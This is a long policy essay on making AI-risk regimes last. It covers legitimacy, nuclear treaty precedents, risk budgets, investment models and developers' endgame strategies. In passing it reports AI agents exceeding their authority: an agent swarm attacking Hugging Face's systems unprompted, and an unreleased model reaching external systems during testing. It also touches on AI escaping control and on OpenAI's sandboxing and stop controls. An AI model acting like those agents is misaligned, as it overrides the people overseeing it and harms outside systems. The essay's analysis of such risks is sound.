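Governments and companies have weak incentives to pay for assets that last. A government that counted only the benefits within a five-year term would count the programme in the first example as a loss of 6 units, even if the danger were certain to last fifty years. Open-source defences are also hard to fund because anyone can use them without paying. Buterin has tried letting the public influence which projects receive money, but critics say this became a popularity contest that neglected obscure software on which everything else depends. In his newer scheme, jurors judge only which of two projects contributed more to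 a given result, and by how much. AI models extend those judgements to thousands of other projects.

The form of funding also affects how long its benefits last. A laboratory can operate for decades, while credits for an AI model run out and the model soon goes out of date. Defenders can still get lasting value from the credits by using them to fix weaknesses in software that hospitals and power companies will run for years.

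## Why arrangements meant to last need consent

Besides steady funding, a permanent inspectorate needs companies to keep opening their data centres to it, governments to keep enforcing its rules against their own firms, and voters to keep electing people who support both. Surprise or force may be enough for a short emergency measure, but a regime that has to last for generations also needs the people bound by it to accept it.

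### The right to rule

*The Legitimacy of Global Governance Institutions* (Buchanan and Keohane, 2006) distinguishes normative legitimacy, an institution's right to make rules, from sociological legitimacy, people's belief that it has that right. An institution can have one without the other. Someone who accepts an institution's authority will follow a rule because of who made it, even if they think the rule is a mistake. That would be valuable in AI, where regulators will have to change the rules often and companies will disagree with many of them.

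Buchanan and Keohane reject three simple tests of the right to rule. Requiring every state's consent would give tyrannies a veto, and a government that abuses its own people cannot confer legitimacy. The consent of democracies is not enough, because weak countries often have no real choice but to join and because democracies neglect foreigners. Worldwide democracy is not achievable, because the world has no common public or elections.

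Their own "Complex Standard" starts with the continuing consent of democratic states that respect rights, which those states might show by periodically reaffirming the founding treaty. The institution must also avoid persistent serious injustice, do more good than any feasible alternative, and behave roughly as it claims to. It must give outsiders the information they need to judge it, and let them challenge its goals and how it is held accountable. They allow that an institution that falls short might still be legitimate if nothing better is feasible, the situation without it would be "sufficiently grim", and it has the means and the will to improve.

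MIRI's draft treaty would have trouble meeting this standard. Only the United States and China would sit on its council at the start, so most democracies would have no vote on amendments, and by this measure China's consent would confer no legitimacy. Yet a ban without China would not stop superintelligence. The treaty's designers therefore need consent both from the governments able to wreck it and from those whose consent gives it authority, and these are not always the same. Buchanan and Keohane also had in mind bodies such as the World Trade Organization, which do not use force, so an agency that could have a data centre bombed should presumably meet a stricter test.

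### What changes with time

A two-year emergency halt might span one American presidential election, while a century-long regime would span 25. If the United States had a 2 percent chance of abandoning the regime in each presidential term, the regime would have a 60 percent chance of lasting the century. If China were equally likely to leave, that chance would fall to 36 percent. If each country instead had a 5 percent chance of leaving per term, it would fall to about 8 percent.

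Buchanan and Keohane argue that support based on moral reasons can outlast support based on self-interest or fear, because interests change and threats stop being credible. Plan A expects China to sign partly because China is behind in AI. If China caught up, it would need some other reason to stay.

Weak legitimacy can raise later risk in several ways, one of which is evasion. NTI, a nuclear security nonprofit, lists six states that the International Atomic Energy Agency found in breach of their safeguards agreements: Iraq, Romania, North Korea, Libya, Iran and Syria. States cheat for many reasons, but inspectors rely on insiders to report what inspections miss. An engineer who thinks the rules exist to protect a rival has little reason to report hidden chips.

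Members of an arrangement may also abandon it. Bostrom (2025), in *Open Global Investment as a Governance Model for AGI*, recalls that Roosevelt and Churchill agreed to continue full nuclear cooperation after the war until both sides chose to end it. In 1946 Congress ended that cooperation by passing the McMahon Act. The agreement was secret, and most members of Congress voted without knowing about it. The broken promise led Britain to build its own bomb at great expense.

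Elections can reverse a policy without any formal withdrawal. Bostrom notes that under American law, a later statute overrides an earlier treaty. A government can also keep an agency but underfund it. The US AI Safety Institute, founded under President Biden, became the Center for AI Standards and Innovation under President Trump. Ferguson (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence and Global Security*, puts its budget at $10 million, less than a senior AI researcher earns at a top company.

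Members of a more durable treaty can also wait longer for safer technology. In the two-country example, a 2 percent chance of departure per term makes the yearly chance of collapse about 1 percent. If safety work cuts the launch risk by 10 percent a year, the earlier formula for a treaty that may collapse implies that the members should launch a superintelligence once that risk has fallen to about 8 percent. With a 5 percent chance of departure, they should launch at about 16 percent, because waiting is more dangerous.

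### The case for acting first

Seeking consent takes time, and there may not be enough of it during the acute risk period. Bostrom thinks building a serious international regime could take many years or decades. Suppose a year of consultation exposes the world to a 1 percent chance of catastrophe each month. Suppose also that the resulting regime has a 1 percent chance of collapsing each year, compared with 3 percent for a regime imposed immediately, and that a collapse has a 75 percent chance of leading to catastrophe.

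| How long the regime must last | Chance of catastrophe if imposed at once | If a year of consultation comes first |
|---|---|---|
| 2 years | 4% | 13% |
| 5 years | 10% | 15% |
| 10 years | 19% | 18% |
| 30 years | 45% | 29% |

On these invented figures, consultation is worth the delay only if the regime has to last more than about eight years, so it makes sense for someone who expects to manage the danger for thirty years but not for someone who expects an exit in five. At the 47 percent yearly risk from six careless developers, imposing the regime would be better however long it had to last. But if rivals speed up when they see an imposed regime coming, as Critch fears, the figures for acting at once are too low.

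People may also come to accept an arrangement imposed on them. American occupation officials drafted Japan's postwar constitution, which has outlasted the occupation by more than 70 years. But the Japanese could amend it through their parliament and a referendum, so keeping it became their choice. An AI regime imposed in an emergency could win acceptance in the same way if its founders really handed over the power to change it.

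Governments could also combine the two approaches by imposing a brief halt and negotiating while it holds, as in Plan A. If the halt removed most of the monthly danger, taking time to consult would add little risk. But the governments running the halt might find it comfortable to let the negotiations drag on.

### The Baruch Plan

In 1946 the United States proposed a permanent solution to the danger of nuclear weapons. *International Control of Powerful Technology* (Zaidi and Dafoe, 2021) describes how a group of experts including the physicist Robert Oppenheimer designed a United Nations agency that would control the world's uranium and run every dangerous nuclear plant. The agency would spread the plants among many countries, so that none would gain a great advantage if the agency collapsed.

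Bernard Baruch, the financier whom President Truman chose to present the plan, made it tougher. He wanted violators punished swiftly, with no veto to protect them. In his speech, printed in Atomic Archive's *The Baruch Plan* (1946), he warned that a country that seized one of the agency's plants might have a bomb within 12 months. "The bomb does not wait upon debate," he said. "To delay may be to die." He hoped success would lead to the abolition of war.

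The order of the steps favoured the United States, which would give up its bombs only after the system was working, while the Soviet Union would have to reveal its uranium resources at the start. Henry Wallace, the American commerce secretary, complained that the Soviets held only two cards, secrecy about their uranium and secrecy about their scientific progress, and that the United States was asking to see both before deciding whether to keep playing. The Soviet counterproposal reversed the order by requiring the Americans to destroy their bombs within three months. Each country would punish its own violators, and the veto would stay.

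Ten countries voted for Baruch's plan in December 1946, but the Soviet Union and Poland abstained, which amounted to a veto. The Soviet Union tested its first bomb in August 1949.

More consultation would probably not have saved the plan. Zaidi and Dafoe call its failure "overdetermined". Stalin was committed to building a bomb and did not want foreign inspectors, while many American officials expected their monopoly to last for years. Inspections thorough enough to reassure Washington would have looked to Moscow like a threat to its survival. Even a signed agreement might soon have broken down.

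The dispute over the veto was also largely pointless. If a great power broke the treaty, the others could go to war whatever the United Nations decided, so the rule Baruch spent much of his effort on would hardly have made anyone safer.

The commission that debated the plan dissolved in 1952, and the much weaker International Atomic Energy Agency followed in 1957. Signore Galilei's *The failed plan to centralize the world's nukes* (2026) concludes from this that partial, targeted enforcement may be far more feasible for AI than a single powerful monopoly.

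### A treaty with a 25-year term

The 1968 Non-Proliferation Treaty was a partial measure of this kind. Five countries kept their nuclear weapons for the time being and promised to negotiate disarmament, while the other members promised not to acquire any. An expert quoted by the Russian think tank PIR Center (2025) said the negotiators did not want to make the treaty permanent from the outset. Article X called for a conference 25 years after the treaty took effect, at which a majority of members could extend it indefinitely or for one or more fixed periods (United Nations, 1995).

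By 1995 the treaty had 179 members. Rauf and Johnson (1995) count about 80 that supported indefinite extension in the opening debate and 10 that opposed it. Kimball and Rydell explain in *The NPT in 1995* (2020) that many countries without nuclear weapons feared a permanent treaty would let the nuclear powers keep their arsenals forever without answering to anyone. Indonesia and South Africa proposed linking the extension to stronger reviews every five years and a list of disarmament goals, including a finished test-ban treaty by September 1996. A Canadian diplomat called the aim "permanence with accountability". Arab states also won a resolution supporting a Middle East free of nuclear weapons. The members then agreed, without a vote, that a majority existed for indefinite extension.

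The NPT has delivered more permanence than accountability. Negotiators finished the test ban in 1996, but it has never come into force. NTI notes that nobody is responsible for verifying disarmament under the NPT. Du Preez's *South Africa and the 1995 NPT Review Conference*, written 26 years later, says that the members were at least as divided as they had been in 1995. The countries without nuclear weapons had given up their strongest leverage, the power to let the treaty lapse.

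That power was also dangerous. An expert in PIR Center's *Experts on the NPT Indefinite Extension* (2025) argues that a single fixed-term extension would have been a "death sentence" for the treaty, which would have expired after 10 or 25 years. The 1995 bargain probably did save the treaty, but it disadvantaged the members who most wanted the treaty to change.

The Non-Proliferation Treaty has lasted more than half a century, while the Baruch Plan was never adopted. This is some evidence that governments accept temporary limits more readily than permanent ones, and may make them permanent after living with them. But the treaty also required much less of the great powers, which shared an interest in keeping other countries from getting the bomb. It has managed the nuclear danger without ending it, and nine countries have nuclear weapons today.

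Zaidi and Dafoe list several reasons why AI would be harder to control than nuclear weapons. Private companies already earn money from AI, so a regime needs both firms and states to cooperate. Outsiders can detect a nuclear test more easily than a training run. A country that can retaliate after any attack gains little from more bombs, but nobody knows of a similar point at which more capable AI stops being useful. The world also saw what happened to Hiroshima before it debated control, and there may be no such warning with AI.

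Reviews would also have to be much more frequent, because the 18 months of rapid progress in the AI Futures Project's example could pass entirely between two conferences held five years apart.

### Who may set the acceptable risk

Any lasting regime has to settle how much danger is tolerable, and the people best able to estimate the danger have no special right to decide that. In *Safety Co-Option and Compromised National Security*, Khlaaf and Myers West (2025) draw on Chauncey Starr, a nuclear engineer who helped found modern risk analysis. Starr thought that in a democracy the technologist's job ends with quantifying the risk, and society then decides whether to accept it. Khlaaf and Myers West accuse AI companies and some safety groups of taking over that decision, using a supposed arms race and speculative existential risks as their excuse.

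For nuclear power, Starr recommended a ceiling of about one death a year for every 10,000 people. The budget worked out earlier, a 0.1 percent chance of extinction a year, would expose each person to ten times that risk. The AI Futures Project's example limit of 1 percent a month for each company comes to about 11 percent a year, more than a thousand times Starr's ceiling. The group may have good reasons for suggesting such a limit in an emergency, but very few of the people who would bear the risk have had a say in it.

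Experts can suggest limits, as the technologist Starr did, provided that elected bodies are free to reject them. Since nobody can measure the hazard directly, legislators could limit the number of serious losses of control and decide in advance what happens when a company exceeds that limit.

### Selling shares in AGI

Bostrom's Open Global Investment model would give outsiders a stake through the stock market. One or more companies, probably American, would develop AGI under government regulation and sell shares to investors worldwide. Rival governments could buy shares too, perhaps up to 20 percent for any one country. The host government would promise not to seize the companies. Foreign powers would then share in the profits and have some votes, which might make them less inclined to race or sabotage the project.

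He points out that a nationalised American project would exclude 95.8 percent of humanity. He uses the Gini coefficient to compare the options. It is 0 when everyone has the same amount and close to 1 when one person has everything. An American project would score about 0.96 even if every American had an equal share, while world share ownership scores perhaps 0.90 to 0.92. His model is slightly fairer by that measure, but both distributions are extremely unequal.

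Investors agree to take a financial risk, but people too poor to buy shares would face the same risk of extinction without having agreed to anything. Buchanan and Keohane similarly complain that the World Bank is highly accountable, but mainly to its biggest donors. Bostrom suggests that governments and charities could hold shares on behalf of the poor. He also concedes that some countries might see a body like Intelsat, the intergovernmental consortium that built a global satellite network, as more legitimate. The United States dominated Intelsat at first, but other members gained more power over time.

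A commenter objected that Bostrom's model would legitimise a huge windfall for founders and early investors, some of whom had made the world more dangerous. Bostrom replied that governments could tax very large gains more heavily, as long as the rates did not become confiscatory. But the model appeals to investors mainly because it would make it very hard for later governments to take the companies away from them. If the public came to see the original division as unjust, the same protections would make it hard to change. Bostrom intends the model only for the period before full superintelligence, but he expects it to shape what follows.

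### What should expire

A sunset clause ends a law or a power on a fixed date unless somebody renews it. It lets the people bound by a regime refuse it at regular intervals, but the regime could fail by accident at each renewal. A treaty that needed ten renewals, each with a 95 percent chance of success, would have about a 60 percent chance of surviving them all.

Different parts of an AI treaty could therefore have different defaults. A limit on dangerous training runs could continue until members voted to lift it, because a lapse might start a race. Powers to search, sabotage or bomb could expire every few years unless a broad group of countries renewed them, because the greater danger with these powers is that officials keep them when they are no longer needed. The reviews in MIRI's draft would not be binding, so its ordinary members would have even less leverage than the countries without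 nuclear weapons had in 1995.

### The United States and China in late 2026

In June 2026 Ferguson saw little sign of an AI arms control agreement between the United States and China, but the two have talked more since then. Axios reported in *U.S. and China agree to 'super intelligence' dialogue amid AI tensions* (September 2026) that Washington had announced regular talks and a channel for AI incidents. Presidents Trump and Xi discussed AI again in Shenzhen in November. Catherine Thorbecke wrote in *The AI arms race has a new front* (December 2026) that Trump said afterwards they had agreed on the need for "joint guardrails" but did not describe any, and that the Chinese account called for keeping AI "always under human control".

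The US Treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, also said that the two leaders had agreed to keep humans involved in every military decision made with AI. Voice of America reported in *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* (November 2026) that no written statement after the talks included this agreement.

These contacts could help in a crisis, and the nuclear powers also began with modest steps. But an unwritten understanding between two presidents gives inspectors nothing to check and binds their successors even less than Roosevelt's promise to Churchill bound Congress. A formal treaty would need a two-thirds vote in the US Senate, and other countries have had no part in the talks.

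### A world in chains

Ord counts permanent oppression as an existential catastrophe even if civilisation survives, and calls such a future a "world in chains". An authority that could stop dangerous AI everywhere would already have many of the tools a tyrant would need. It would know where the advanced chips were, could use force in any country and might control the strongest AI systems. Forethought's *AGI and World Government* suggests that the first project to build superintelligence might be able to disarm every other military power without bloodshed.

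The risk of permanent tyranny should be added to the other risks. Suppose a regime cuts the yearly chance of an AI disaster from 0.5 percent to 0.05 percent, but has a 0.1 percent chance each year of becoming a permanent tyranny. The total chance of disaster over a century falls from 39 percent to 14 percent, so the regime is still worth having. If the yearly chance of tyranny were 0.5 percent, the total would be 42 percent, and the world would be slightly safer without the regime.

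Tyranny is also the main exception to the claim that lasting arrangements need consent. Rulers have always needed soldiers, officials and taxpayers to cooperate, and regimes have fallen when enough of them refused. Rulers could do without that cooperation if they had the loyal AI police that Aschenbrenner fears and the AI revenue that Kulveit and colleagues describe. People therefore have to secure their power to change a regime while it still depends on them.

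Forethought's *What an international project to develop AGI should look like* proposes giving one international project a monopoly on AGI, making it harder for the leading country to slide into dictatorship, and avoiding locking in major decisions where possible. Bostrom describes a safeguard in which data centres run only while enough countries keep sending them coded signals. Two-thirds of the countries acting together could shut the data centres down, but no single country could. This would protect people against rulers who need those data centres to stay in power, but not against rulers who had secretly built others without the safeguard.

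## What developers and safety groups assume about the end

The companies building the most capable AI have published their own strategies, but most don't say explicitly whether the danger ever ends. Readers can compare the strategies by checking whether each identifies a condition in which the danger would be over, who would bring that condition about, why it would last, and what work would continue afterwards.

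Readers often have to infer whether developers and safety groups expect AI danger to end. A metaphor such as "adolescence" suggests that it will, but doesn't commit the writer to that view. A proposal for inspectors suggests that the danger will need permanent management, though the person proposing it may expect inspections to end eventually.

### Anthropic's rite of passage

Amodei came closest to naming an endpoint in his 2024 essay *Machines of Loving Grace*. He proposed an "entente", a coalition of democracies that would secure its own chip supply, keep chips from its rivals and build powerful AI quickly. The coalition would use its lead to gain military superiority and offer a share of AI's benefits to countries that joined. In time, even hostile governments might choose to accept the offer rather than keep competing. He hoped the democracies could make their advantage last and bring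 about an "eternal 1991", a reference to the year the Soviet Union collapsed.

This plan specifies who would act and why the result would last, but it mainly addresses the danger of authoritarian domination. A coalition could defeat every rival and still lose control of its own AI. The physicist Max Tegmark raises this objection in *The AGI Entente Delusion*. He calls the strategy fundamentally flawed and against American security interests, regardless of one's ethics or geopolitical views, because developers are likely to build AGI before anyone knows how to control it. A critic in *Current Affairs* complained that Amodei divides the world too simply into good democracies and bad autocracies.

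In *The Adolescence of Technology*, Amodei is more worried about the democracies themselves. He ranks democracies with advanced AI second, after the Chinese Communist Party, among the actors who might misuse it to seize power, and notes that some safeguards against this are already eroding. He still wants a democratic coalition to become dominant in AI so that it can contain autocracies. But he also wants firm limits on what its members may do to their own citizens, including a ban on mass surveillance and mass propaganda.

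Much of that essay suggests a one-time exit from the danger. Amodei calls creating thinking machines the "hardest and final challenge" that a young technological civilisation faces. He expects the critical period to fall within the next several years, while China still cannot make enough advanced chips, and he wants democracies to use that time to build powerful AI more carefully. He imagines a civilisation that has reached adulthood, in which people have "addressed" the risks.

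The practical measures look more like permanent management. Anthropic has to keep upgrading the filters that block help with biological weapons. In some models, these filters account for nearly 5 percent of the cost of answering users, and Amodei fears that competitors will drop theirs to save money. He expects AI to keep making destruction easier unless people keep responding, and he gives no test for whether people have dealt with the risks. He thinks safety might last mainly because he hopes trustworthy AI will help people anticipate and prevent later problems, though he says this is not guaranteed.

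### Slowing down for the treacherous stretch

Amodei explained in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026) that two developments had convinced him by September 2026 that companies should slow down. AI had become much better at building its own successors, and a swarm of OpenAI's agents had attacked the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, although nobody had told them to. He feared that within 6 to 12 months a more capable swarm with similar flaws could take over much of the internet.

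He proposed three steps:

- Each leading company would let outside evaluators work inside it with the access of employees.
- Companies in democratic countries would agree on safety standards and limits on the rate of progress, with help from their governments.
- Democratic governments would try to coordinate with authoritarian ones, as far as they could verify compliance.

Anthropic immediately committed itself to the evaluators, whom Amodei compares to the supervisors that regulators place inside banks. Bank supervision has no planned end, so the comparison suggests ongoing oversight. His reason for slowing down is more temporary, since he thinks even an extra year or two of alignment research before models reach critical levels of capability could greatly reduce the risk.

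*We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) contains the same mixture. Amodei calls the present "this most treacherous stretch of the journey", which implies that later stretches are easier. He also writes that people can never reduce the risks to exactly zero but can make them "very small".

Whether that would be an exit depends on how small the risks become and how much work it takes to keep them there. Suppose the dangerous period lasts three years with a hazard of 5 percent a year, for a total of 0.15. If the hazard then falls to 0.1 percent a year, the next 150 years add as much danger as those three. If it falls to about 0.0001 percent a year, the level of natural catastrophes, adding that much takes 150,000 years. Only the lower rate looks like an exit, though either could be called very small.

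Amodei wants legislation built on five principles. Companies would assess the risks of their models, submit to tests and audits, and host the embedded evaluators. A speed limit would keep AI from fully taking over its own improvement, and companies would pace the advance of the most capable models. *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay* (Lotz, 2026) reports that he wants any federal law to set a minimum that states can exceed. He also wants companies to remain liable for harm they cause through carelessness, even if they obey the new rules. Assessments, audits and liability would matter for as long as companies release models. A speed limit could more easily be temporary, since its purpose is to give safety research time to catch up.

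Anthropic has also acted alone, with its six-week training delay and experimental 14-day waiting period. It wanted the delay to allow time to improve the next model's alignment and the security of its weights, the numbers a thief would need to copy the model. Lotz quotes Amodei's view that six weeks is "very substantial" when American companies are rarely more than a few months apart. But gaining the extra year or two that Amodei wrote about in September would take roughly nine to seventeen delays of that length. A single company would lose its lead long before then, which is why he emphasizes coordination.

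In June 2026 Anthropic called for the world to have the option to "slow or temporarily pause" AI development, in a passage quoted by the blog post *Anthropic self-improvement, pause* (2026). Scientific American reported that the company cited agreements on intermediate-range nuclear missiles as a loose model. The mathematician Noah Giansiracusa told the magazine that he did not consider it a genuine call to slow down. In November Amodei still described stopping or pausing AI development as infeasible and undesirable. The two positions can be reconciled, since a company may want the option to exist without wanting anyone to use it yet, but they leave it largely unclear when Anthropic would want to use it.

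In *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz (2026) writes that Amodei asserts, without argument, that good operations and moderate caution can make the risk acceptable. Mowshowitz considers this the most important point. Anthropic needs it to be true because the company hopes to lead a "race to the top" on safety while staying at the front of the race to build superintelligence. Amodei partly answers the objection by saying the company would stop if it came to believe that nobody could build AI safely. That promise would be much more useful to outsiders if they knew what evidence would convince the company of this.

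### OpenAI's moving limit

OpenAI's early plans gave more weight to getting through one dangerous period. In its 2018 charter, it promised to stop competing with any careful, value-aligned project that came close to building AGI first, and to help that project instead. In 2023 it set up a team to solve the main technical problems of aligning superintelligence within four years, largely by building an AI that could do alignment research. It disbanded the team the following year.

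OpenAI expected oversight to continue. In *Governance of superintelligence* (2023), its leaders wanted strong public control over the most powerful systems and thought people around the world should decide the limits democratically. They admitted they did not yet know how to design a process for this.

OpenAI's recent writing describes a less definite end to the danger. In *Our principles*, OpenAI's chief executive, Altman (2026), describes a strategy of "iterative deployment", in which society gets used to each level of AI capability before the next one arrives. He expects several periods in which companies and governments will have to solve serious safety or social problems before going further, but he names no condition under which the danger would be over.

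OpenAI went further in November 2026 with *People must remain in control of the future*, in which Altman and the company's president, Greg Brockman, call for limits on how capable superintelligence becomes relative to people. The limits could rise as safety methods improve and people become more capable. A developer would have to show that its safeguards were good enough before passing each threshold.

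OpenAI's call for shared limits on superintelligence is hard to reconcile with the idea that aligning a superintelligence would end the danger. *OpenAI Calls for Shared Limits on Superintelligence to Keep Humans in Control* (Faisal, 2026) quotes a sentence saying that even a perfectly aligned AI "may also be beyond our control" if it is vastly beyond human understanding. The aligned superintelligence McAleese describes would make people safe by acting for them, and Plan A ends with a handover to aligned AIs. OpenAI's leaders instead want people to keep control, so somebody has to keep enforcing the limit.

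### What a rising limit does to the hazard

OpenAI suggests measuring progress by perplexity, a score of how well a model predicts text. A perplexity of 4 means that, on average, the model is as unsure of the next piece of text as if it were choosing between four equally likely options. Jakub Pachocki, the company's chief scientist, had proposed it as a shared measure a week earlier (Stanciuc, 2026, *OpenAI's chief scientist calls for industry-wide limits on AI models*). The score takes little compute to calculate. But it measures prediction, so people would still have to work out at what score a system becomes too hard to monitor. Two models with the same score could also differ greatly in what they can do after further training or with better tools.

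Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get*, points out that the proposal doesn't specify the first limit, who would check compliance or what would happen to a company that broke the rules. The education writer Stephen Downes, in a short commentary also titled *People must remain in control of the future* (Downes, 2026), calls the proposal a fancy way of saying that there are no limits.

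Downes is right that a limit people can always raise does not cap capability in the long run. Such a limit could still cap the yearly hazard if developers raised it only when better safeguards offset the added danger. But the total risk would still grow each year. Suppose society tolerates a hazard of 0.2 percent a year, AI starts at that level, and safety work would halve the hazard every five years if capability stood still.

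| How fast developers raise the limit | Yearly hazard | Chance of catastrophe in 100 years | Chance it ever happens |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fast enough to use up every safety gain | Stays at 0.2% | 18% | certain |
| Half as fast | Halves every 10 years | 2.8% | 2.8% |
| Not at all | Halves every 5 years | 1.4% | 1.4% |

The first row describes permanent management, and the second describes a slow approach to an exit. OpenAI's two principles are compatible with both. A company under commercial pressure would probably use each improvement in safety to justify a more capable model, which leads to the first row. The hazard it tolerates would have to fall over time to reach the second.

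### OpenAI's day-to-day controls

OpenAI's working documents are mostly about continuing control. *Managing frontier AI risk*, from November 2026, describes three stages that repeat with each new model. During research, the company keeps models in sealed computing environments without live internet access, and a central system can stop a job's output within 35 seconds. When staff start using a model, the company tests its alignment and watches its behaviour closely. After public release, it focuses on preventing large-scale misuse and misaligned behaviour.

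OpenAI's policy proposals take the same approach. *Democratic governance of frontier AI, part II* asks governments to adopt safeguards now, learn from experience and strengthen the rules as AI improves. It also describes a brief "defender's window" in which AI may help people fix weaknesses in software faster than attackers can exploit them. The window may close, but the company expects decisions made during it to affect security for much longer.

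OpenAI's best argument that a good outcome would last is that no small group would hold most of the power. In another policy statement, OpenAI says a future with broadly distributed power would be safer because more people could help build defences. Distributing power could protect people against a tyrant, but it also increases the number of actors who might misuse AI. OpenAI relies on society-wide defences to deal with them.

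### Google DeepMind and Meta

Google DeepMind's April 2025 paper on AGI safety covers AI that can match or outdo the top 1 percent of skilled adults at a wide range of non-physical tasks, but it doesn't cover strategy for systems far beyond that level. The researchers expect capabilities to grow without large sudden jumps, which would let them test their methods on each generation before building the next. They plan to train models to behave well, and to monitor and restrict them in case the training fails.

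The company's Frontier Safety Framework works in a similar way. It sets "critical capability levels", such as the ability to give serious help with a biological attack. Under the September 2025 version, a model that reaches one of these levels needs a safety review before public launch, and some internal uses also need one. This suggests that control has to continue for as long as models improve. An exit is still possible if progress is smooth, but it is less likely to come from a single dramatic launch.

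Meta more clearly suggests a turning point. In July 2025 its chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, wrote that the rest of the decade was likely to be "the decisive period" for the path of superintelligence. He wanted everyone to have a personal superintelligence and contrasted this with central control of AI that replaces most human work. Outlook Business' *OpenAI Warns of 'Potentially Catastrophic' Superintelligence Risks* mentions that Meta had also renamed its AI research arm to emphasise superintelligence.

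Zuckerberg's decisive period concerns who gets the benefits and the power, not whether the danger will be over by 2030. Meta's Frontier AI Framework, published in February 2025, applies to individual models. Meta would stop developing a model that could make a catastrophe possible in a way that nothing else does if it could not reduce the risk. At a lower level of risk, it would keep the model from public release until it had added enough safeguards.

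### ControlAI and the Center for AI Safety

*A Narrow Path*, published in 2024 by the campaign group ControlAI, sets out one of the most explicit sequences, in three phases. Governments would first prohibit the development of superintelligence for 20 years. They would then build international institutions strong enough to survive rivalry between states and rogue developers' attempts to break the rules. Finally, scientists would learn to measure and predict AI's abilities well enough to build transformative AI that people could control.

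The ban aims to buy 20 years, and moving past it depends on scientific progress. If, after 20 years, researchers still could not predict what a system would do, the reasons for the ban would remain. ControlAI's founder, Andrea Miotti, continues to campaign for the first phase. In *Governments Must Prohibit Superintelligent AI While We Still Can*, Miotti (2026) urges governments to act without waiting for another warning. The prohibition would prepare for an exit, but the institutions enforcing it would probably have to outlast it, because even after controlled AI existed, someone else could still build an uncontrolled version.

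The Center for AI Safety's best-known statement, a single sentence published in 2023, compared the risk of extinction from AI with pandemics and nuclear war. People manage both of those dangers without expecting to end them, but one sentence is weak evidence of a strategy. A paper by the center's director, Dan Hendrycks, and his coauthors is better evidence. They want states to maintain a standoff based on the threat of sabotage, and to keep dangerous AI from terrorists. This is clearly a plan for permanent management, although it is not an official plan of the center.

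*The Problem* (2024) says that MIRI's research scientists expect an unprecedented catastrophe if anyone develops smarter-than-human AI this decade. This prediction is about building it soon, so it is compatible with MIRI's hope that people could build it safely after much more work.

### The strategies side by side

The table below combines these strategies with the plans from earlier sections. An answer marked "Inferred" follows from a group's proposals, but the group has not stated it as its endgame.

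| Group | Condition for an end | Who would bring it about | Why it would last | Work that continues |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Civilisation reaches "adulthood" and makes the risks "very small" | Careful developers and a coalition of democracies, with wider coordination if possible | A lasting democratic lead, and help from trustworthy AI (inferred) | Audits, embedded evaluators and misuse filters (inferred) |
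| OpenAI | None in Altman's principles; limits on AI rise in steps | Companies, governments and the public | People stay in control and share power widely (inferred) | Threshold tests, monitoring and resilience |
| Google DeepMind | Superintelligence is outside the scope of its 2025 safety paper | Developers, for the technical work | Safety methods keep up with gradual progress (inferred) | Model tests, monitoring and access controls |
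| Meta | A "decisive period" ends around 2030, though the danger may not | Companies that give people personal superintelligence (inferred) | Many people have the technology (inferred) | Risk thresholds for each model |
| ControlAI | Scientists can build transformative AI that people control | Governments first, then scientists | International institutions withstand rivalry | Enforcement against rogue developers (inferred) |
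| Center for AI Safety | No final solution, in the paper by Hendrycks and his coauthors | Rival states | Each can sabotage a bid for dominance | Surveillance, agreed thresholds and protection against terrorists |
| MIRI | People know how to build superintelligence safely | Governments impose a halt, and researchers use the time | An aligned superintelligence prevents later disasters (inferred) | Chip monitoring and enforcement until the ban ends |
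| AI Futures Project | People are "very certain" that AIs are aligned | The United States and China, then aligned AIs | The AIs can block war and treaty violations | Human governments make everyday policy |

The groups that want the longest delays also describe most clearly how the danger would end, because anyone asking governments to stop a profitable technology has to explain what they are waiting for. A company that keeps releasing products can leave that question open. Some companies may have thought just as much about the end but said less in public.

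### Rules for one model at a time

The developers' safety rules mostly apply to one model or one training run at a time. For example, OpenAI announced in *Path to Astra* in September 2026 that Astra was the first model to reach its "Critical" threshold for cybersecurity. With the right tools, Astra could find unknown flaws in many well-protected systems and develop ways to exploit them without a person guiding each step. OpenAI therefore required stronger safeguards for Astra's release.

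Checking each new model suits permanent management fairly well, because there will always be another one to check. But the yearly risk budget covers all developers together, so a company that reviews only its own models cannot keep total risk within it.

The approach fits a decisive transition less well. If one system could permanently change who or what controls the world, approving it would be like the launch decision in Binder's model, and a fixed safety threshold would be the wrong rule. Suppose a company may launch any system with a risk below 5 percent, and its safety work halves the risk every three months. It could launch a system at just under 5 percent today, but that would be much too early. Waiting three months would remove nearly 2.5 percentage points of risk, while a background hazard of 0.1 percent a year would add only about 0.025.

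A staged process also works best when each stage gives developers a chance to correct mistakes. OpenAI can withdraw an ordinary product that causes problems, but it could not withdraw a superintelligence that had escaped its control. Much of the danger could also come before public release, during training or internal use. Developers have begun to respond to this. After an unreleased model reached external systems during testing in August 2026, OpenAI paused its largest planned run of reinforcement learning, which trains a model by rewarding success, and began to rewrite its safety rules, according to eWeek's *OpenAI Overhauls AI Safety Controls as Models Reach 'Critical' Cyber Threshold* (2026).

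OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* followed in September. The company now thinks developers should document why a frontier reinforcement learning run is safe before continuing it. Ideally, they would write a safety case, a structured, evidence-based argument like the ones engineers prepare for aircraft and nuclear plants. OpenAI calls this an aspiration because each new level of AI capability can bring unexpected behaviour. This reservation matters most for the largest leap, because a decisive transition would need the strongest safety case but the evidence from earlier models would be least reliable.

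Anthropic has the opposite mismatch. Its strategy seems to require oversight for many years, but it adopted its training delay and waiting period voluntarily and could drop them. Amodei's proposed legislation would partly fix this by making some of the company's practices mandatory for everyone. Until it passes, the long-term parts of the strategy depend on the company keeping its good intentions and on investors tolerating the cost.

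### The case for leaving the end open

A company may have good reasons not to publish an endgame, because nobody knows how AI will develop and a detailed plan for a distant endpoint could soon be wrong. Altman says OpenAI must be prepared to change its positions as it learns. He recalls its early fear of releasing GPT-2, a 2019 language model. The fear turned out to be misplaced, but it led the company to adopt iterative deployment. Amodei similarly wants limited rules at first, with stronger ones if evidence of danger appears. MIRI, whose strategy was far more decisive, also warned in 2017 against locking in a favourite version of the long-run future.

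Announcing an endgame could be dangerous. If Anthropic or OpenAI published a plan to gain a permanent advantage and end the danger from AI, rivals would have reason to hurry or to sabotage the plan, as Critch and Hendrycks each argue. Even a peaceful plan might alarm governments if it depended on one company having the first superintelligence.

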